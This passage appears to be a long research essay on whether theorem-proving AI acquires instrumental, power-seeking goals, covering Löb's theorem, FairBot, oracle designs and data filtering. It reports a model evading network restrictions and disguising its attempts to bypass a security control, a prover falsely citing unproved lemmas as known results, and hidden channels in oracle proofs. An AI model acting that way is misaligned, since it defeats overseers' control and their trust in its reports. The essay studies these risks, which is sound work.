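Researchers do not appear to have measured POWER in proof search, but the definition can be adapted fairly naturally by averaging over target theorems instead of reward functions.

As a toy version, suppose a prover will receive one of four targets, each equally likely, and scores 1 if it can finish within two steps. Three of the targets are the claims about odd numbers: that the sum is a perfect square, that doubling n multiplies it by four, and that the first thousand add up to a million. The fourth is that there are infinitely many primes. Assume the second and third targets take more than two steps without the formula, and the fourth takes more than two steps with or without it. A prover that has already proved the formula then scores 3/4 on average, while one that has proved only the weaker claim scores 1/4. As with the woman's map, the result depends on the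 distribution of goals. If every target were about primes, having the formula would not help.

Most individual proof steps have little effect on POWER, because a patient agent loses almost none by taking a step it can reverse. A search program can usually return to an earlier state after a bad tactic, so it loses only the computing time it used on that tactic. The main sources of POWER in proof search are therefore proved lemmas and remaining computing time.

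A proof of 0 = 1 would give a prover the equivalent of almost unlimited power. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the prover could then prove any target in a few more steps. No such proof exists if the axioms are consistent. But if the checker had a fault that let it accept 0 = 1, using the fault would help with almost every target, including false ones. This is a clear case of instrumental convergence within mathematics, and it requires no knowledge of people or machines.

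Designers therefore add further checks. The prover in *Reap* replays a finished proof from the beginning and has Lean check it again. Jain and colleagues accept a proof only if it uses the standard axioms and leaves no gaps. These checks reduce the danger, but proof-checking software can contain errors too.

The basic model doesn't include being switched off. Its states are lists of goals, and none represents a machine without power. If someone unplugs the computer, the search stops at whatever state it had reached. No tactic makes this more or less likely, so the best policy is the same whether or not it might happen. The process normally ends in a finished proof, and the prover earns its reward by reaching it.

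In Jain and colleagues' model, the search can choose to stop at any point, and it must stop when it runs out of money. Because spending counts against it, stopping is often the best choice. If a shorter proof would be worth 2 cents to the user but cost 5 cents to find, the search should end with the proof it has. Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its paperclips is different because using more resources doesn't count against it.

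The budget fits the usual argument about power more closely. A prover with $3 can do everything that a prover with $1 can do, and more, so a larger budget is better for nearly every target. But the user sets the budget, and no action in the model can raise it. Minsky's machine pursues more computing power because its plans can include using the planet's resources. If engineers added an action that raised the budget, a prover could learn to take that action on hard problems without having any concept of money.

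### Does a strong prover need to be an agent?

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects Yudkowsky's main remarks on mathematical AI from a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He observed that human mathematics is "very much about goals", since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But he thought a machine might instead memorise a huge number of fairly shallow patterns in proofs, while an outer program like AlphaZero's directed the search. The outer program might be powerful enough "without being reflective", that is, without reasoning about itself. He therefore thought it could be much easier to build a superhuman prover that was not an agent, though he wasn't sure it would work.

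Ngo was more optimistic and expected that a system trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without having any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that this underestimates what mathematics requires. People prove theorems by reusing abilities that their ancestors needed for making tools and dealing with one another. If a machine had to develop similarly general abilities to become a great mathematician, those abilities might also work on tools and people. He compared this to a machine that drives only red cars but could easily drive a blue one if pointed at it.

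AlphaProof was close to the machine Yudkowsky described, with a network that proposed steps and an outer program that searched through them. Its results at the Olympiad show that this design can solve hard competition problems. But it failed on all nine Erdős problems, while a simple agent built on a general language model solved them. This is some evidence that harder mathematics needs broader abilities.

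That evidence has weaknesses. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the nine problems because an agent built on the same language models had already solved them, and this choice favours the simple agent. The general model was trained on a great deal of mathematics written for people, so its advantage might come from that knowledge rather than from being more like an agent. Versions of the simple agent with smaller language models solved none of the problems either. A fairer test would compare the general model with a mathematics-only system trained with a similar amount of computing power.

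The simple agent reflects on its own work in a limited way. If an attempt ends without a proof, it writes a note about what it has learned, and the next attempt starts from that note. The notes are about lemmas and failed arguments, so the agent could write a good one about why an induction failed without knowing that it is a program or that someone could delete it.

### When the checker accepts the wrong thing

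A prover can produce a proof that passes the checker and still not prove what people wanted. In Tsoukalas and colleagues' experiments, the agent proved formal versions of two Erdős problems that used the wrong notion of density. The researchers corrected the statements, and the agent solved them again. In another case, the agent answered a question about real-valued functions, but the mathematician who had posed it said he had meant complex-valued ones. These were mistakes in writing down the question, and the agent could not have detected them from the formal statement alone.

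In its failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. The researchers explicitly told it not to do this, but it continued. It also sometimes claimed that an unproved lemma was a known result when no such result existed.

Lean lets a prover mark a gap and work on the rest, so an attempt counted as a proof only once it had no marked gaps. None of these attempts got that far, but the researchers found the problem in the agent's highest-rated attempts. A second language model had rated unfinished proofs for qualities such as plausibility, so that the search could build on the best ones. A proof with one gap that looked minor may have seemed nearly complete. The final check was reliable, but the ratings sometimes favoured attempts that only appeared to make progress.

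Measures of quality have the same weakness. Jain and colleagues note that a prover can make a proof very short by calling a single automated procedure, even if a reader can't learn from it why the theorem is true. In all these cases, the system produces the wrong proof, or part of one, but doesn't try to change anything outside mathematics.

### When subgoals leave mathematics

A prover can have a subgoal outside mathematics when something outside the proof makes success more likely and the prover has an action that affects it. Many leading provers already have some actions of this kind. Jain and colleagues' prover, for instance, can run Python programs and read and write files as well as use Lean. A model of such a system that includes only tactics as actions leaves out part of what the system can do.

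OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model with broader access, built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about how often a given distance can occur between points in a plane. During limited internal use, it also took actions that its instructions prohibited, and OpenAI paused access to it.

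The incidents OpenAI describes were not clearly mathematical. In the first, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the challenge's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then published its result. In the second, OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem, but does not say what kind. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and when a security control blocked it, it disguised what it was doing.

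Both incidents fit the pattern of an instrumental subgoal. Getting past a barrier was useful only because it helped the model publish a result or find a solution. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers. But neither incident shows that the model wanted power in general, or that learning mathematics caused this behavior.

Part of the explanation may be that the model forgot its instructions. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this model to remember them kept it within its instructions for longer. Forgetting doesn't explain the second incident, though, because the model's reasoning included an explicit goal of getting around the control. OpenAI later restored limited access with a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can seem acceptable when the overall result is not. OpenAI reported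 no serious evasions over the next several weeks.

A prover also needs persistence to prove hard theorems. When one lemma fails, it has to try another, possibly for days. A system that can only apply tactics will just attempt more proofs. If engineers give the same system access to files, programs and a network, it may also try to get around security controls.

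## What happens when questions about agents are put to a mathematical oracle?

A prover that can only send proofs to a checker has no files or network to misuse. People could use such a prover as a mathematical oracle, a system that answers mathematical questions, ideally with proofs that a separate program can check. Many of the questions AI safety researchers already have for an oracle come from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, including agents that reason about themselves and their successors. These questions would expose an oracle trained only on mathematics to the concept of agents, even if its training data had never mentioned them.

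### Trusting a successor

Researchers use the term "tiling" for a process in which a machine builds an improved version of itself, which builds another, and so on. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, raises the problem of how the original machine could trust its descendants. One way would be to prove that every conclusion a successor reaches is true. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a proof if both machines reason from the same consistent axioms.

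Let T be a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ mean "φ has a proof in T". It is possible to write □φ as a statement about numbers, so T can reason about its own proofs. Löb's theorem is:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove "if φ has a proof in T, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. Suppose φ is the statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof in T, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in T.

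The theorem follows from an earlier result by Kurt Gödel, that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that φ has no proof in T. If T can't prove φ, adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has also proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result it must be inconsistent, and since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

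Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the consequences for successors in 2013. According to the summary in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. For example, an agent could use arithmetic with three extra axioms. The first is that arithmetic is consistent, and each of the others is that arithmetic plus the preceding axioms is consistent. This agent can approve a successor with the first two axioms, which can approve one with only the first, which can approve one with none. After these three replacements, the last agent can't approve even a copy of itself.

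This "Löbian obstacle" affects other theories of agents too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and proposes two replacements. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests avoiding the problem by making the successor very close to an oracle, able to prove theorems but not to act. The original agent then no longer has to declare in advance that all the successor's judgements will be right.

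Engineers who build self-modifying systems today mostly rely on tests instead of proofs. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), a system can change only a small adapter and the software around a fixed model, and each change must pass a statistical check with a limited error budget. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop anyone from building such a system, but a statistical check gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

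### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

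Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players that are programs and can read each other's code. One strategy is for a program to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect. Running the opponent's code to see what it does also fails, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

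Barasz and colleagues instead describe FairBot, a program that cooperates if there is a proof in arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as everything provable in arithmetic is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, it seems that they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The two programs may have different code, but arithmetic proves each of these lines:

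1. □A → B, because the second program cooperates if there is a proof that the first will.
2. □B → A, for the same reason.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the lines above.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. A real program can't search through every proof, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if both programs search all proofs up to a large enough length.

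FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses several other designs, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. FairBot remains a standard example, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the same proof.

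A current prover would probably find the five-line argument almost immediately. The difficult part was inventing FairBot and asking how it would play against another FairBot.

### Guesses about proofs and predictions about oneself

Most reasoners have to act before they can prove everything relevant, so they need probabilities for unproved mathematical statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats these probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no reasonably fast trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from its prices.

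For example, about one in ten statements of the form "the nth digit of pi is 7" should be true for digits that nobody has had time to calculate. Suppose a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. If the reasoner kept selling these shares at 5 cents, a trader who bought one a day would gain 5 cents a day on average, without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move towards 10 cents.

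*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a computer program can meet this condition. The program combines more and more possible traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade. It is far too slow for practical use, but it achieves a kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned only that its price for a statement would later be above 80 cents, it would already price the statement at 80 cents or more.

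Predicting one's own behaviour raises another difficulty. If a program asks a perfect predictor whether it will print 1, then does the opposite of what the predictor says, any definite answer is wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with a predictor that answers some questions at random. This "oracle" is a mathematical device, not an AI system. Suppose the program asks whether its chance of printing 1 is above one half. If the predictor answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 half the time. Its chance is then exactly one half, which is the borderline case where the predictor may answer randomly.

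Agents that use such a predictor can reason about one another without an infinite regress. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach to players who know only the general class of games and strategies they might face.

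### What people hope to get from an oracle

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, describe computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as early mathematical oracles. They hope better ones could help researchers prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. Computer algebra systems complement theorem provers. In one example, the prover Isabelle and the algebra system Maple together proved that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ when n ≥ 5. Isabelle handled the induction and Maple multiplied out the powers, and neither could solve the problem alone.

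However, algebra systems can make mistakes that a prover wouldn't. One gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is undefined when n is −1. The correct integral in that case is the logarithm of x. Sarma and Hay worry that a larger AI system could exploit such errors to manipulate its users. They recommend building algebra systems inside provers, or checking the combined results with a separate program.

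Zoellner's *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* is much more ambitious. Its 20 entries include designing encryption that no future AI could break, defining programs whose effects are limited in space and time, and making a chatbot that is provably helpful, harmless and honest. Another entry defines an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living people, given infinite time to study the world the AI created, would approve of it. Zoellner assumes the oracle can turn a question written like an Olympiad problem into a formal one.

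Commenters objected that this assumption takes most of the work for granted. For example, researchers had spent years trying to formally specify a machine that just makes diamond. The definition of alignment also has problems, because people with finite memories couldn't understand everything even in infinite time, and people with greatly enhanced minds might no longer share our values. Zoellner replied that he only wanted to refute the claim that provers wouldn't help at all, and that perhaps two or three of the entries were practical with systems that would exist soon.

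*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests communicating with an untrusted oracle through interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls, and a friend says they are different colours. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers in a row would convince the man of a difference he can't see. Similarly, a verifier that keeps its random choices secret can check answers to extremely hard problems, such as how to play many board games perfectly.

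The proposal also tries to prevent the oracle from choosing among correct answers. If a question has 1,024 correct answers, the oracle's choice can carry ten bits of information. Users can therefore ask for the shortest correct answer and, if several are equally short, the first alphabetically. Only one answer is then acceptable, and an interactive proof can confirm that the oracle gave it.

But the oracle can still refuse to answer, and it might do so to steer its users towards other questions. The proposal describes this as a potentially fatal obstacle. Users could decide in advance which question to ask after each possible response, but they would need to know the direction of their research before they began. They would also need mathematical definitions of the things they wanted, and they mostly lack these in alignment.

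### Alignment theory with AI help in 2026

Alignment researchers now use AI systems for theoretical work, though these systems contain information about far more than mathematics. Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was again leading the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. ARC's researchers use AI extensively, and ARC was hiring someone to automate more of its work. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

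Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, retells a *New York Times* story about one of them, Mike Winer. He couldn't prove a conjecture about simplified networks, and he asked ChatGPT to state it concisely and unambiguously. It produced two pages of mathematics in 77 seconds. He then asked it to prove or refute the conjecture without tricks that avoided the point of the problem. ChatGPT replied that the statement was plausibly true and gave several pages of unfinished arguments. Winer told it to try harder, and while it worked for more than two hours, he supervised eight AI agents doing other research.

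More institutions are starting to work on such questions. According to the introduction to Jackson's interview *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman and Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September, and it plans to hire dozens of theorists.

AI systems do well in alignment research when their results are easy to score. Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, as measured by public benchmarks. The best agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But there is no such benchmark for a new definition of trust between agents. Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop", which looks good in the short term but doesn't solve the problem.

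### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's dialogue about a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory, explains why safety and usefulness may conflict. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could cause harm. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon, decides not to tell it about people, and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob objects that the time it takes to answer could carry information, so she makes it always answer after the same delay. She then suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world, and Bob replies that an untrustworthy AI could use even that answer to help a hostile one.

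Finally, Alice proposes an AI that tries to prove a theorem people have already chosen. A verifier reads the proof, outputs only 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might be safe, but says it is now useless, because in his group's work on AI, people very rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true. He thinks the oracle would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but his own field only a week or a month.

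Bob's estimate may be too low now that researchers can run provers thousands of times. A researcher who had thought of 50 programs for the prisoner's dilemma could ask a prover how each would play against the others, then improve the promising ones. For programs like FairBot, this doesn't require a strong prover, because Barasz and colleagues had a simple program that could work out the results. But somebody still had to suggest the candidates. Many of the mathematicians interviewed by Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, at a conference in July 2026 also said that solving open problems is only part of mathematics (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

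Alice's last suggestion is to let the oracle propose theorems, such as one describing the form of an agent that can trust its successors. Bob fears that the oracle would "smuggle in some deadly trick of decision theory" that would let it take control. A design for an agent gives the oracle many more ways to influence the world than a single bit does.

Such a trick could be hard to see. Consider a program that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and follows a rule that looks cautious. It first searches for a proof of this statement, S:

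if the program takes the $5 note, it gains $5, and if it takes the $10 note, it gains nothing.

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5 note. Otherwise it takes the $10 note.

Suppose S has a proof. The program then takes the $5 note and gains $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10 note, and in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false. So if S has a proof, S is true. This implication is provable in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem S is provable in arithmetic too. With enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5 note.

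*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) includes such "spurious proofs" among the subtle flaws a highly intelligent system might have. The theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate also makes this program choose badly, and a designer could easily miss the difference.

### What the checker can confirm

A proof checker would accept the proof of S, because S follows from the axioms and the program's definition. But as with the misstated Erdős problems, the checker can't verify that a definition means what its users intended.

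For example, suppose researchers want a program that always accepts shutdown. They define this as stopping within one second whenever an operator presses a button. A program that locks every operator out of the room satisfies the definition, because nobody ever presses the button. The researchers could also require the program not to interfere with access to the button, but they would then have to define interference. Each added condition may rule out one bad program but still allow others.

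A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. If an oracle proves that every agent with five desirable properties is safe, the proof may work only because no agent can have all five. The researchers can guard against this by asking the oracle to prove that at least one such agent exists. They would still need to check that the agent resembles something they could build.

### The question and the answer

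A question about agents can teach a mathematics-only oracle concepts it might never have put together by itself. For example, to ask whether an agent can trust its successor, people have to define actions, goals and successors. The oracle wouldn't learn from these definitions that it is an agent, but a question about oracles, checkers and the people who read their output would come close to describing its own situation.

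Users can sometimes avoid this by doing the translation themselves. They could ask the oracle to prove "A and B" from □A → B and □B → A instead of describing FairBot. That request doesn't mention programs or cooperation. This is harder for a question about successors, because the problem would keep its structure even if every name were a meaningless label.

The answer can be dangerous even if the oracle learns nothing from the question. Suppose the oracle proposes the rule about the banknotes because it leads to a short and surprising theorem, and engineers then use the rule in a machine. This could happen even if the oracle had no goal outside mathematics and no idea that engineers exist. A hostile system might choose the flawed rule deliberately, but an ordinary search for interesting theorems could also find it by accident. Hiding the question's meaning doesn't prevent this, because people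 restore the meaning when they use the answer.

### Four formats for an answer

How much an oracle can influence people depends on which parts of the answer it chooses. FairBot would have led to a different exchange in each format:

| Format | What people provide | What the oracle chooses | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | FairBot and the claim that two copies cooperate | Whether to give a proof to the verifier | Whether the claim is the one they meant |
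| Proof of a fixed statement | FairBot and the same claim | Which valid proof to print | Whether the claim is the one they meant, and what to learn from the proof |
| Free choice of lemmas | FairBot and a general aim | Which results about it to prove | Which results matter, and what is missing |
| Free choice of definitions | The problem of cooperation | The program and the claims about it | Whether the design is any good |

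Many yes-or-no answers together can carry a lot of information, even though each carries very little. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give an example in which users consider any message of up to five bits safe but need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes ten bits. The users could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but the combined answer could be dangerous even if each half is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend rewarding each oracle only for its next answer and settling that reward before asking anything else. This is easy with proofs, because the proof checker can settle the reward immediately.

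A printed proof lets the oracle pass more information to its readers. If the proof contains 20 variables and the oracle picks each name from a list of 32, the names alone can carry 100 bits. A simple program can rename the variables before anyone reads the proof, but it can't remove the information carried by the oracle's choice between two methods of proof. Users who need only the result can throw the proof away, as Alice does, but then they don't learn why the theorem is true.

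If the oracle also chooses the lemmas, it can mislead people without proving anything false. It might prove many attractive results about FairBot but omit that FairBot cooperates with programs it could safely exploit. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a related problem with forecasts. In their simulation, a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a prediction, but a published prediction of 6 attracts customers and investors and raises the profit to 7.8. Reading a theorem can't change whether it is true, but if an oracle keeps producing results about one kind of agent, researchers may build that kind because they know the most about it.

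Letting the oracle choose the definitions is the most useful format, because the oracle then does the part of the work that Bob says takes most of the time. But it also leaves people with the hardest judgement. Winer let ChatGPT choose the wording of a conjecture, but he already had the conjecture in mind and could compare the two pages with it. Someone who asks an oracle for a new theory of trustworthy agents has no theory in mind to compare the answer with.

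## Can withholding knowledge prevent any of this?

Several proposals for safer AI depend on keeping a system ignorant of something. Whether this can work depends largely on whether the system could deduce the missing knowledge from what it still knows. The system can also learn from the questions it is asked. For example, an oracle that has never encountered the idea of an agent learns of it as soon as someone asks a question about agents.

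### Science without people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Deceiving people should be much harder for a model that has no information about them. It would still have more information about the world than a system trained only on mathematics, because engineering problems contain physical facts.

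Hubinger doesn't claim that the choice of subjects would be enough. He expects that the best possible STEM AI would have convergent instrumental goals that put it at odds with people, so developers would have to prevent training from producing that kind of model. Even a model that thought only about science might build a second model that thought about other subjects. He suggests either preventing the model from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal, or limiting that search to a short way ahead.

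Hubinger refers readers to *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on systems that don't model how people think, behave or judge. They imagine an AI that designs a city's public transport. Engineers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. This is fairly good evidence that the designs are good if the AI has no model of people, but an AI that has one may have produced designs that are only good at winning approval.

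Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and good designs always pass review. If bad designs pass 10% of the time, about 91% of the designs that pass are good. If the system learns what reviewers like, and its bad designs then pass 80% of the time, only about 56% of the designs that pass are good.

Keeping a system ignorant of people doesn't fully solve this problem. When reviewers reject a design, engineers adjust the system and try again, which gradually favours flaws that reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker. They also argue that programming mistakes would be less dangerous in a system without human models, because it would know less about how to manipulate people. If a mistake reversed the system's goal, it would be better for that goal to be about abstract puzzles than about what people value.

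A proof checker already checks proofs independently, so withholding knowledge about people adds little there. It matters more when people have to judge whether a definition is good.

The main drawback of keeping a system ignorant of people is that it becomes less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant mention theorem proving as a task that doesn't require a model of people, but say it isn't obvious how to turn success at it into a better future. Hubinger thinks STEM AI could help cure major diseases but would be useless for aligning later systems, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. STEM AI might therefore make dangerous AI easier to build without making it any safer. Keeping a system ignorant of people also limits how closely people can supervise it, because it can learn about them from their corrections.

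### Taking facts out of the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's ignorance lasts. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They tested the models with harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones.

A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words. The strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller set for the final stage. A weaker filter removed the same documents from the main set. For the final stage, a second program reviewed the flagged documents, and the weaker filter removed only 4.96% of that set. The review and its preparation added less than 1% to the amount of computation.

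| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each answer scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25% on each of these tests. The filtered models scored close to that when they couldn't compare the possible answers, and they lost little or no general knowledge.

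O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been withheld. The models substantially resisted this training over 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred.

However, the filtered models could still use the facts when a prompt supplied them. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, largely prevented the models from using the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

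In later experiments, described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) withheld medical knowledge by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in computing power. One reason to filter so finely is that models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

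In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the model with both needed 2.09 million. They judged recovery by how well a model predicted medical papers, so some of the quick recovery may come from learning how such papers are written.

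*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried to confine knowledge of biology to one part of a model during training so that researchers could remove that part afterwards. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering the training data did.

Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise without any precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. These results are therefore more encouraging for keeping a system ignorant of computers than for preventing it from acquiring a tendency.

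### Facts and theorems

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains why removing a concept from a model may not be enough. In its example, a model can define a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as a big striped animal that gallops. Developers remove the tiger concept but keep "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for other animals. A user can then restore the concept by describing a big striped cat.

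But the model can't deduce from these definitions that tigers live in India. It needs some evidence about India to learn that. Similarly, a mathematics-only system can derive the majority theorem from its axioms, so withholding the theorem only means the system has to do more work to get it. The existence of an off switch, however, doesn't follow from those axioms, so if that fact is withheld, proving theorems won't reveal it.

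The biology experiments fall between these cases. A missing biological fact doesn't follow from mathematics, but a model might infer it from other facts about chemistry or living things. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. For theorems, we already know that the remaining axioms are enough, but not how much work a particular system would need to derive them.

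This difference also affects how hard the filter is to undo. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the main obstacle for someone who wants to restore the biology knowledge, and report that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. A prover can make its own data about decision theory by proving theorems, and a person can give it the definition of a decision process in a paragraph.

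### Deleting decision theory from a library

Suppose engineers delete all the reinforcement learning, economics and game theory from a large library of formal mathematics before training a prover on it. They keep optimisation, probability, algebra, analysis and order theory, which studies relations such as "less than or equal to".

| Deleted idea | What the library still contains |
|---|---|
| A policy | A function from one finite set to another |
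| A decision process | A collection of Markov chains (random processes whose next step depends only on the current state), with a choice between them |
| The orbit of a reward function | The orbit of a function under permutations |
| The best policy | The solution to a linear optimisation problem |
| The best strategy in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss | A pair of linear optimisation problems with the same answer |

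The update rule of value iteration is also easy to recover. It turns any guess V at the states' values into a new one:

new V(s) = R(s) + γ × the largest expected V(s′) over the available actions

Here s′ is the next state. The proof that repeated updates lead to a single answer starts with two guesses that differ by at most 10 at every state. Neither averaging over possible next states nor choosing the largest of several averages can increase the largest difference. Multiplying by γ then reduces it, to at most 9 if γ is 0.9, then 8.1 after another update, and so on towards zero. Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard theorem in analysis, shows that such a process always leads to exactly one answer, which here is the value of the optimal policy in each state.

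An optimisation problem about water gives the same numbers as the woman's evening. One litre enters a network of pipes at the corner, and a tenth of the water leaks away at every step. If a valve sends it all left, 0.9 litres reach the café after one step and 0.81 litres are there after two. Over all steps, these amounts add up to 9, which is also the discounted number of visits to the café. Setting the valves to send the most water through the most valuable places is the same problem as choosing her policy.

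The engineers could go on to delete Markov chains, which would damage probability, and linear optimisation, which would damage combinatorics. But the lemma that a larger set of options is never worse needs little more than the idea of a maximum, and a library without that idea would lose much of mathematics. The engineers would also have to classify results that belong to more than one subject, such as the theory of random sequences in Zhang's work on Q-learning.

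The deletion still removes the combined definition of a decision process, the worked examples and the reason for caring about them. Without these, a prover would need a long search to find the right definitions on its own. So the deletion could make a large difference to a prover that chooses its own questions, but almost none to one that receives the definition from a user.

### Restrictions on something other than knowledge

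Developers can also restrict a system's goals or capabilities. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent earns reward only during the current episode, which ends when the door opens. A plan to seize power outside the room can't increase that reward, because its effects would come after the episode ends. AIXI, Hutter's earlier design, has no such limit and would eventually seek power to control its rewards.

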